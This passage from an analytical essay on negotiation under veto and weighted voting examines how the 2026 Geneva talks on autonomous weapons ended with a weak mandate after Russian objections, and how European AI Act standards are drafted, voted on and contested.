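A trade that would benefit both sides can still fall through, often because the votes come at different times. Suppose the committee votes on measure 1 in March and on measure 2 in September. Q keeps its side of the deal in March and P collects its 6. In September P can vote against measure 2 and save itself a loss of 2. No court will enforce the promise, but P would risk losing the next deal with Q. If that deal would be worth another 4, P does at least as well by keeping its word when the chance of a next deal is one half or more. The chance is well above that in a committee that meets every month, but probably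 below it at a conference that meets once a decade with new delegates each time. Delegates may also lack the authority to deal. A negotiator from a ministry of defence cannot promise a concession that belongs to the ministry of trade, and delegates on a committee that covers one technical subject have nothing to offer a member whose grievance is about another.

Putting both measures to one vote solves the timing problem, but only if whoever controls the agenda agrees to combine them. R has good reason to ask for separate votes, and if the chair grants the request, the deal again depends on promises.

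Some issues also cannot be traded. A *core issue* for a member is one it would leave or block over, and a *peripheral issue* is one it would concede in exchange for something else. In the example, measure 1 was peripheral for Q because Q lost only 2 from it. If Q had lost 7, the simple trade would have left it worse off by 1, but P could have added a concession worth 2 to Q elsewhere, and both would have gained. If Q had lost more than 10, P could not have compensated it out of P's own gains. If Q believes no concession could make the measure acceptable, a better offer may even do harm, because Q's supporters will want to know why it is negotiating over the measure.

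To other members, a core issue looks the same as a peripheral one for which a member demands too much in return. Every member has an incentive to describe its objections as matters of principle, since it can get larger concessions if the others believe it. Storable votes make this exaggeration harder because each member has a limited stock of votes to use across decisions. In ordinary committees, the others can only judge by the member's past behavior, particularly whether it has ever rejected a deal it wanted.

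## One state against the majority: the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, Russia was content with existing law, but most of the other 127 states wanted to open negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human control. After five days and a night, they settled for an agreement to work on "an instrument" by 2028, leaving its legal force undecided.

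### A convention that any party can stop

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its five protocols each cover one kind of weapon or hazard, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be a sixth protocol. The 128 parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. A group of government experts works on drafts between meetings.

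All these meetings decide by consensus, meaning that one objection can block any decision, even on the agenda. Løvold (2026) points out in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that many international forums let a majority settle procedural disputes, but the CCW does not. He cites Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the convention began as an aspiration and gradually became a requirement.

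The Guardian, in the summary given by Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), counts 30 years since the convention last produced new law regulating weapons. (The parties did add a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.)

### Ten years of expert talks

The CCW has had a formal expert group on autonomous weapons since the end of 2016. In 2018 most parties wanted to move the subject to a higher level of negotiation, but Russia and a few others stopped them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*. In 2019 the parties agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon because a machine cannot be.

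The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, went much as the seventh would. Human Rights Watch (2021), which campaigns for a ban, listed 40 countries that wanted new law and held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing it. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support. The conference gave the expert group ten days of meetings in 2022 and told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the Swiss delegation, speaking also for Germany, regretted that some countries had misused the consensus rule. Russia and Cuba also blocked Ireland's proposal for informal consultations about the protocol on incendiary weapons.

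In 2023 the parties revised the mandate, asking the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts finished on 4 September 2026 and adopted the elements by consensus, but the United States and Russia demanded cuts to the text in return for joining the consensus. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), they and others removed references in widely supported passages to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The text now referred only to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch still thought the remaining text was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

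### The quarrel over observers

The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, alongside civil society groups, and observers have customarily been able to speak. In recent years the EU has used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. In 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the annual meeting's rules of procedure only if observers faced restrictions, and the parties met informally instead (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The presidency became hard to fill. Reaching Critical Will (2025), which monitors disarmament talks, reported that the Eastern European states had given up their turn to nominate a president for the 2026 review conference, and found this unsurprising after the procedural blocking of earlier years.

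In the week before that conference, Russia raised the matter at two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war. It wanted to confine observers to a single segment at the end of the day and require them to speak "in a non-politicised manner". If any party reported a breach, the segment would have to stop. Ireland, which held the EU Council presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Løvold reports that the United States, the United Kingdom and Panama also objected. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

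On Monday 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference on the same grounds. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which cites the German news agency DPA. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, halted proceedings before noon to look for a compromise. He was still looking six hours later, and The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* quotes the Russian representative promising him "full, positive and constructive support". The talks then continued behind closed doors for much of the week.

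Delegations sometimes raise a side issue so that they can drop it later in exchange for a concession. No report mentions Russia offering to drop the observer question in return for softer language on weapons. Russia had also made the demand at the two smaller meetings, where there was no mandate on autonomous weapons to bargain over. It probably wanted the EU kept quiet as an end in itself. But the dispute also used up time, which mattered far more to the majority than to Russia, because only the majority needed a decision by Friday.

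The closed format also gave Russia more than it had asked for. Russia's conditions would have let observers speak at the end of each day, but the consultations on the last night were for parties only. The EU's 27 members could still speak there as states, but campaigners and countries outside the convention could not. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the president about the exclusion.

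### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The majority's main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish the negotiations in one year. The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP) saw drafts consistent with his sequence of events. By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that somebody has not accepted. The text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument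 or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". According to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, Russia was meanwhile asking for changes to passages of the conference report unrelated to autonomous weapons.

The text then went through the following versions.

| When | What the states would undertake | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The majority's opening proposal |
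| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing humanitarian law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol" | The puzzling word "framework" goes |
| Later that night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A treaty is now only the default |
| Later still | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The default goes too |
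| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left open, but the content named |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and the named content both go |

On Friday afternoon the majority accepted weaker content to keep a protocol, which would still have been a treaty even if it did little more than restate existing law. During the night it gave up the treaty as well, and the middle versions resemble a mixture of binding and non-binding measures for which France had been seeking support. In the 2:00 version, the majority seems to have offered to drop its demand for a treaty in exchange for naming "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both were removed without replacement.

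The accounts record little movement by the United States toward the majority. The 2028 date survived, although the United States had wanted five years. "An instrument" goes slightly further than the "possible measures" of 2021 or the "elements of an instrument" of 2023, but the verb is again "elaborate", as in 2021. The United States probably gave up little by accepting the date, because a state that likes the present law loses nothing if 2028 arrives without a text. The veto holder in the bargaining models can let a deadline pass in the same way.

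Delegates in the corridors also discussed Russia's claim that it had no choice. The head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. A negotiator without authority is hard to bargain with because neither arguments nor concessions can change his position, and at 2:00 on a Saturday morning nobody could check his claim. But the proposal to negotiate had been public before the conference opened, so if Moscow had sent no instructions to accept it, that was presumably deliberate.

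### Why Russia accepted any text

Konstantin Vorontsov of Russia's foreign ministry told the conference that existing international law fully applies to autonomous weapons and needs no modernisation, Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* reports. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said in the same newspaper that Moscow fears restrictions would cover highly automated systems already in service, and wants states to agree on what they are regulating before they set a date for signing.

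In the proposer and veto model, Russia is a veto holder whose ideal is the status quo. On a scale of strictness from 0 (existing law and nothing more) to 10 (a complete ban), Russia is at or near 0 and refuses every rule above it. The model therefore predicts no new rules, and the conference adopted none. The conference did adopt a mandate, but that is a decision about procedure. A state at 0 can accept any mandate that leaves it free to refuse the result, as the words "by consensus" do here.

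By the same reasoning, however, Russia could have accepted "negotiate, by consensus". It would have kept its veto over the treaty and avoided being the delegation that delayed everyone until dawn. One explanation for its refusal is that opening negotiations on prohibitions comes close to admitting that existing law is insufficient. Another is that preventing negotiation in Geneva leaves other states with less text to take to another forum, as happened when the Arms Trade Treaty conference was blocked and the finished text went to the General Assembly.

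The simplest explanation for Russia's repeated refusals is that they kept working. The majority had signaled that it would accept a very weak agreement rather than none. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told journalists, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Each weaker draft gave Russia more reason to expect that another refusal would weaken the text further. Some diplomats on the other side were still relieved. One from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

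### Was Russia really alone?

On the last night, a diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. In the same dispatch, which HeadTopics carried as *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, Meyer said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that others stood behind Russia.

Both may be right, because they were talking about different things. The diplomat was talking about whether to negotiate something, and on that even the Americans seem to have been flexible. The Guardian's sources accused Russia of filibustering but said US delegates were looking for a path to consensus. Whether the result should be binding is a separate question, and the United States and Israel openly opposed binding rules. The Guardian also named the UK, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement,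 and Kommersant describes all six except France and Germany as sceptical.

The evidence on France and Germany conflicts. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists both among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable to negotiate binding rules. Both could have signed such a call and then argued for something softer in a closed room, or reporters may have described their positions at different points in a week when France was promoting its hybrid. This is hard to settle because the informal format let observers see little of who objected to what.

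A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose Russia's ideal is at 0 on the scale, the United States' is at 1 because it would accept guidelines, a group of cautious allies' is at 3, and the majority's is at 8. Starting from 0, each will accept a rule up to twice as far along as its own ideal, so Russia accepts nothing, the United States accepts up to 2, and the allies accept up to 6. Russia's veto holds the result at 0. Without Russia, the result could have reached only 2, because the United States would have vetoed anything further. Russia was therefore the only obstacle to the first 2 points and one of several obstacles to the other 6.

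The night's drafts fit this fairly well. The majority gave up the certainty of a treaty in steps. The earlier steps suited the United States and perhaps several of its allies, and only the last, at 3:30, seems to have been made for Russia alone.

The idea that other states hid behind Russia's opposition therefore holds on whether the instrument should be legally binding, at least for the quieter sceptics. It doesn't fit the United States well, because Washington had published its opposition in advance. Western governments also objected to some of Russia's obstruction, and the American and British delegations both spoke against its conditions on observers. The United States has used obstruction too. In April 2026 it refused to accept emerging technology as an agenda item at the UN Disarmament Commission, which suspended its opening meeting (Flatoff, 2026, *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends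 Meeting over U.S. Objections*).

### 163 votes to 5

Three weeks before the conference, on 29 October, the UN General Assembly had voted on a resolution in favour of negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and the abstainers included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos*. (Infobae gives 164 votes in favour.)

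The Assembly does not count abstentions towards the threshold, so the five opponents cast 3% of the 168 votes that counted. Even under the two-thirds rule that the Assembly uses for important questions, they would have needed 57 votes to block the resolution, whereas a single party was enough to block a decision in Geneva.

The Assembly's vote does not oblige states to negotiate or to obey whatever the negotiators write. A government can support the resolution in New York in October and ask for a non-binding agreement in Geneva in November without breaking a promise. So 163 is probably too high an estimate of the support for a binding treaty. Most reports put the number of states that wanted one at about 100.

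China's position also shows that a vote may reveal little. China abstained, though it says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this stance carefully cultivated ambiguity. At the conference, according to the Guardian, China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one. It risked nothing by doing so while Russia was certain to object.

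A majority in the Assembly can adopt a treaty, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty, or convene a conference to write one, as it did with the nuclear ban treaty. But neither treaty binds a state that stays out.

### In the room or in control

Supporters of consensus point out that a rule on weapons matters most for the states that build and use them. Kozyulin's example of the alternative is the Arms Trade Treaty, which he describes as a diplomatic achievement on paper that was adopted in haste under public pressure and changed little in practice. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Thöni, the conference's president, called the two-year mandate a "concrete result". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty. The expert group's September text lends their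 view some support, because Russia and the United States accepted it and it is now a shared starting point.

Critics answer that the same states control what the shared starting point contains. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned at an earlier session of the expert group that a poor definition adopted only for the sake of consensus could damage discussions for decades. The United States replied that the group could have both quality and consensus. The September text counts against that reply, because the passages on reliability and predictability that were removed to reach consensus were close to the core of what many states wanted to regulate.

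The disagreement is over whether taking part in negotiations has ever led a military power to accept a limit it would otherwise have refused. The convention's strongest example is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which the major powers accepted. But few armies had a stake in blinding lasers, whereas many now have one in autonomy. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few places, although IBTimes UK cites experts who see no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Ten years of expert meetings on autonomous weapons have produced principles and elements but no obligation.

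Delay also changes the status quo. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues that rules will be much harder to make once armies have used such systems for years. If so, two more years of talks will help the side that opposes rules, because by 2028 more states will have weapons they do not want to give up.

### Making the treaty somewhere else

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines left the convention in the 1990s and concluded their own treaty in 1997, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did the same in 2008. In this approach, the states that want a strong rule write a treaty together and leave it open for the rest to join. A state that objects can stay away but cannot stop the others from agreeing. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who was involved in the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that negotiators can finish such a treaty within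 15 months.

Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. Supporters expected the treaties to influence them anyway, by making the weapons disreputable and pressuring states that still used them. When the 2021 review conference failed, campaigners proposed the same approach for autonomous weapons. Stern judged that it had largely worked for mines.

The mine ban has weakened since then. Several countries have withdrawn from it, as Swissinfo noted before the 2026 conference. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, left because they feared an attack by an army that had never given up its mines. This is a serious problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons made outside the CCW. The Guardian reported that European and NATO states, including Ukraine, were willing to support a new protocol inside the CCW, where Russia would have had to agree to it too. A government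 that would limit its drones if Russia did the same may well refuse to limit them alone. Compliance would also be harder to check than under the mine ban, because a state can count and destroy its mines, while a drone's autonomy may depend on its software.

However, the option to leave can help a majority facing a veto even if nobody uses it. If the majority had been ready to leave on Friday night, Russia would have had to weigh a weak mandate in Geneva, which it could control, against a treaty written without it. Russia might not have cared, as it ignores the mine ban. But the United States seems to have wanted a consensus text, and a credible threat to leave might have shifted its position somewhat.

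That threat was missing. Before the conference, a few people had called for a parallel process. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and other countries to prepare one. But no government had announced one, and Meyer's remark about empty hands implied that his side had no other forum. The deal now makes leaving harder. Løvold told Reuters that an earlier draft looked designed to keep the talks trapped in the consensus process for years, and the final text has much the same effect. Until 2028, a government that doesn't want to choose between a weak rule with Russia and a strong one without it can say that the Geneva talks are still going on.

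## Countries vote, civil society comments: European AI standards

A single country cannot block a European AI standard the way Russia could block a treaty text in Geneva. National standards organisations decide by weighted vote. Consumer groups and trade unions work on the same drafts but have no vote, so they can only try to change the wording, which matters because it has legal effect.

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Most of these requirements are broad. For example, a company that provides such a system must manage the system's risks and make sure that people can oversee it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks private standards organisations to set out the details in *harmonised standards*. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that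 follows the standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that the authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

A company may comply without following a standard, but then it has to show that its own approach is good enough. The EU's Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wrote to the Commission in September 2025 that following a standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, also cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

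The EU has relied on such standards since 1985, mostly for product safety, where a laboratory can, for example, measure the amount of a chemical in a toy and compare it with a limit. The people who write a standard for software that ranks job applicants have to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, which is a political choice that no laboratory test can settle.

### From working group to Official Journal

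The Commission gave the work to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, a joint committee on AI. Its main task is to write standards on risk management, quality management, trustworthiness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment (how to check that a system complies).

A draft begins in one of the committee's working groups, where experts appointed by the national bodies try to reach consensus. For the standards organisations, consensus means only that there is no sustained opposition from an important interest. The draft then goes to *public enquiry*, in which each national body invites comments from anyone in its country and casts a vote. The working group normally deals with the comments and revises the text, and the national bodies accept or reject the result in a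 *formal vote*. If it passes, the Commission decides whether to publish the reference.

| Participant | While experts write the draft | At the enquiry and formal vote | After adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards bodies | Appoint experts | Vote | Can ask for a revision |
| Individual experts | Write the text | Advise their national body | No formal role |
| Consumer, worker and environmental organisations | Send experts, sometimes lead groups | Comment, no vote | Can lobby the Commission |
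| European Commission | Observes and advises | No vote | Publishes the reference or refuses |
| EU governments and the European Parliament | Governments can send officials as experts | No vote | Can object formally to a published reference |

The Commission has no vote either, but companies have little use for a standard it has not referenced, so its objections carry weight during drafting. A trade union with the same objections would have to persuade the working group. In late 2025, Commission officials reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed improvements it would need to qualify for a reference. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite, according to the December 2025 issue of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*.

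The AI Act also lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if finished standards failed its assessment.

### How many countries it takes to block a standard

The formal vote gives more weight to larger countries. For many years a standard needed 71% of the weighted votes. The Internal Regulations of CEN and CENELEC now appear to require the same double majority as the Council of the EU, 55% of the members and 65% of the population, but count only the countries that vote for or against. Under a 2022 EU law, only national standardisation bodies can make decisions on standards that the Commission has requested, which seems to leave the AI Act standards to the 29 members from the EU, Iceland and Norway.

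If these are the rules and all 29 vote, a draft needs 16 countries, because 15 of 29 is only 52%. Any 14 countries can therefore block it. A smaller group can also block it if it has a little over 35% of the 29 countries' population. Germany and France together have about a third, which is just short. Adding Belgium brings the total to about 36%, so the smallest blocking minority is three countries. If all 34 members vote, blocking takes any 16 countries, or three as large as Germany, France and Turkey.

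SC 42, the global AI standards committee of ISO and IEC, had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Each country has one vote on a draft international standard, and the draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative. If the same 29 countries voted under this rule, Malta's vote would count as much as Germany's, and any eight countries (28%) could block a draft.

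Small countries that want to stop a text are therefore better off in SC 42, where they need eight votes instead of 14, while large countries are better off in Europe. A company or consumer group that hopes to defeat a European draft would do best to start in Berlin and Paris.

Companies find this easier. Each country's position comes from its "mirror committee", a group of experts who follow the European work, and a multinational firm can have staff on several at once. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, reported in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) that Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21. An employee who leads a delegation can't simply cast the country's vote as Microsoft wishes, because the mirror committee still has to agree. But Germany has 18% of the population in the 29-country count,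 more than half of what a blocking minority needs.

Trade unions could in theory use the same route. At a meeting of standards officials in January 2026, ETUC (2026) pointed out that it could vote only through the national bodies, and that it did not have 34 experts to cover them all.

The two committees also share some work. For instance, a standard on how AI systems record events started in SC 42 and is also meant for Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory complains that large technology companies favour the international standards, which it says often conflict with the AI Act. Following a second committee is also expensive for a small organisation. When SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025, none of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend in person, so they had to report on the meeting from its documents.

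### Counting the experts

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of JTC 21's members, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified as many as it could. By January 2025 it had identified 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Academics accounted for 16% and civil society organisations for 9%, or about 13 people. The group also obtained information about the national committees in France, the UK and the Netherlands, and put their corporate shares at 56%, 50% and 58%.

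The Commission initially acknowledged, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that industry made up most of the participants, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said the committee had more than 200 registered experts.

That makes the 55% much less certain. If there were exactly 200 experts, Corporate Europe Observatory missed 57 of them. The corporate share would be 39% if none of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies, and 68% if all of them did. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because the missing experts have no obvious reason to all be of one kind. But company staff may be easier to find online than independent experts, which would make 55% an overestimate.

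A year later the Commission cited a different result, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had sent its members in March 2025. According to the Commission, it showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be compatible, because many consultants could describe themselves as independent. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' count were treated as independent, only 38% of the 143 would be company employees. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how the task group classified people.

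The main question is therefore whether consultants are independent, which a head count can't settle. Several people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory described experts who seemed unconnected, backed the same point in meetings, and later turned out to work for the same large technology company. Because the process looks for sustained opposition, an objection carries more weight when it seems to come from several independent experts. These interviews can show that the practice exists, but not how common it is, and the interviewees may have been more critical than the average member.

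### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was letting private bodies write law without transparency or balance. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It also proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare conflicts of interest.

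Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. She wrote that the Commission had disclaimed responsibility for the content of the standards and for how CEN and CENELEC wrote them, and that this was hard to reconcile with recent court rulings. The Court had held in 2016 that the Commission must subject this work to "detailed monitoring".

In its reply, the Commission accepted that duty and said that seven officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 and that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it rejected the proposal to copy the expert-group rules. It argued that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal refers to it. On this view,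 the public's right to read a finished standard does not extend to records of who asked for which wording.

The Commission's strongest argument addresses only part of the complaint, because publishing affiliations does not require banning anyone. Its other objection was that disclosing members or content could affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which depends partly on selling standards.

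In April 2026 the Ombudsman wrote that transparency remained an open issue and that the Court had not yet decided whether the public interest requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her letter, published with the file of the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), asked what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later her office announced the outcome under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The campaigners got a request to the Commission, but by then the first AI standard already had legal effect.

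### What organisations without a vote can do

EU law recognises four organisations that speak for interests national bodies may neglect. ANEC represents consumers, ECOS environmental groups, ETUC workers, and Small Business Standards (SBS) small firms. They are called *Annex III organisations*, after the part of the EU's standardisation regulation that sets the criteria for them. The EU funds much of their work, with average annual grants of €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS, €366,000 to ETUC and €1.65 million to SBS. These grants cover standards on all subjects, not only AI.

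ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have little formal power. According to CEN's *Formal Vote*, they may submit an official Opinion on a draft at the formal vote stage. ETUC told the January meeting that this right has "limited teeth". An Opinion draws attention to a position but does little else, and ETUC rarely submits one.

They have more influence over how the committee works. SBS leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which gives it some control over the agenda for three of the most important drafts. ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness that it proposed with SBS, and publishes the newsletter that lets outsiders follow the committee. Other civil society groups also take part, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. An expert from the nonprofit SaferAI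 attended the November 2025 plenary in a national delegation, and so has a route to a vote that ETUC's staff lack.

SBS is an awkward case because small companies are a minority in standards work, and the law treats them as one, but they also have to comply with the standards. They may want requirements that are short and cheap to meet, while consumer groups want thorough ones.

Tracing a particular clause to a particular group is hard because participants are not allowed to reveal who said what outside the official minutes, and CEN and CENELEC don't release working documents. This confidentiality protects everyone, but it disadvantages civil society more than companies. A company that loses an argument over a clause can still decide how to comply with it, while a campaign group usually responds to losing by telling the public, though the rules limit what it can say.

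The working group on risk management set aside contributions towards a catalogue of risks, presumably a list of harms that providers would have to consider, so that it could finish the main standard sooner. According to the December issue of ETUC's newsletter, the group planned to take up the catalogue as a separate project in 2026. The decision was a defeat for the contributors, who may not have included ETUC. The newsletter doesn't name them, although CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* confirms that ETUC worked on the risk management standard. A separate catalogue could still be useful, but companies would have less reason to use it if the main standard alone gave them a presumption of conformity.

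The clearest success for the public-interest side concerned the meaning of "risk". SC 42 had published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, and Europe could have adopted it for the AI Act's requirement on quality management. But that standard treats risk as a risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage its own risks well, for example by insuring itself against lawsuits, without reducing the risks to people. JTC 21 wrote a new standard instead, EN 18286.

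Consumer and worker groups wanted this protection, but the decisive step was the Commission's ruling that the international standard was unsuitable. ANEC worked on the new text from the start. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits it with arguing for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability, but does not name any clause that ANEC changed. At most, this suggests that groups without a vote do better when their argument is also a legal one that the Commission can enforce.

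### The shortcut of October 2025

The Commission's first request set an April 2025 deadline for the standards. The committee missed it, and a new request moved the deadline to August 2026, when the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect. By September 2025 the secretariat of JTC 21 expected the first standards only in the second half of 2026. In slides for the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), it explained that the work was complex, that many experts had never drafted a standard, and that building consensus "does take time".

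On 30 September, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14–16 October, they adopted two exceptional measures. First, a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". Second, CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft without a formal vote if it won a positive vote at the public enquiry.

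According to the CEN and CENELEC boards' *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, where there was no formal vote, the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the *next* version of the standard.

Under the normal procedure, a national body can approve a draft at the enquiry, ask for changes to one clause, and check the revised text before the formal vote. Under the shortcut, it can't check the revised text before a vote. The draft then resembles the single offer in the veto models, which the other side can only accept or reject. A blocking minority can still reject the whole draft at the enquiry, but a country that wants a standard and dislikes one clause has no good way to use its vote. Organisations without a vote lose more, because comments are their main way to influence the draft. They may also lose the chance to submit an Opinion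 if there is no formal vote.

The small drafting group also changes who shapes the text. Choosing people who are already active saves time, but it favours employers who can pay for someone to be active. ETUC made the same complaint about standards work in general in its January slides, saying that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part.

Leaders of several of the AI standards projects soon objected. On 23 October they asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, arguing that a group of handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the basic principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The project leaders had a stake in this, because the boards were taking control of drafts away from them, but they also knew best how the drafts had been progressing.

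CEN and CENELEC replied the same day, calling the departure from consensus "exceptional" and meant to deliver the standards on time (MLex, *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say*, 2025). They also said in their defence that the working groups would still see each draft, that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, and that they had consulted the Annex III organisations before deciding. They did not say whether those organisations had agreed.

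The boards did not withdraw the decision, but the committee softened it. According to the November issue of ETUC's newsletter, JTC 21's chair wrote an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account. At the plenary in Copenhagen that month, the leadership presented a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, which suggests that some comments would not have to wait for the next version. Commission officials there supported the boards and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

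### The first standard

The draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, reached the enquiry without help from the new drafting group. Its working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October, the first day of the boards' meeting. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June. They did not publish a vote count in their announcement or say whether there was a formal vote. The draft must have won enough support to go forward. But direct publication after a positive enquiry would not normally take five months, so the working group probably dealt with at least some of the comments first.

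CEN and CENELEC published the standard, EN 18286, in July. The Commission then published a reference to it, and companies could rely on it from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes it as the first harmonised standard supporting the Act. It came a year and a half after the original deadline.

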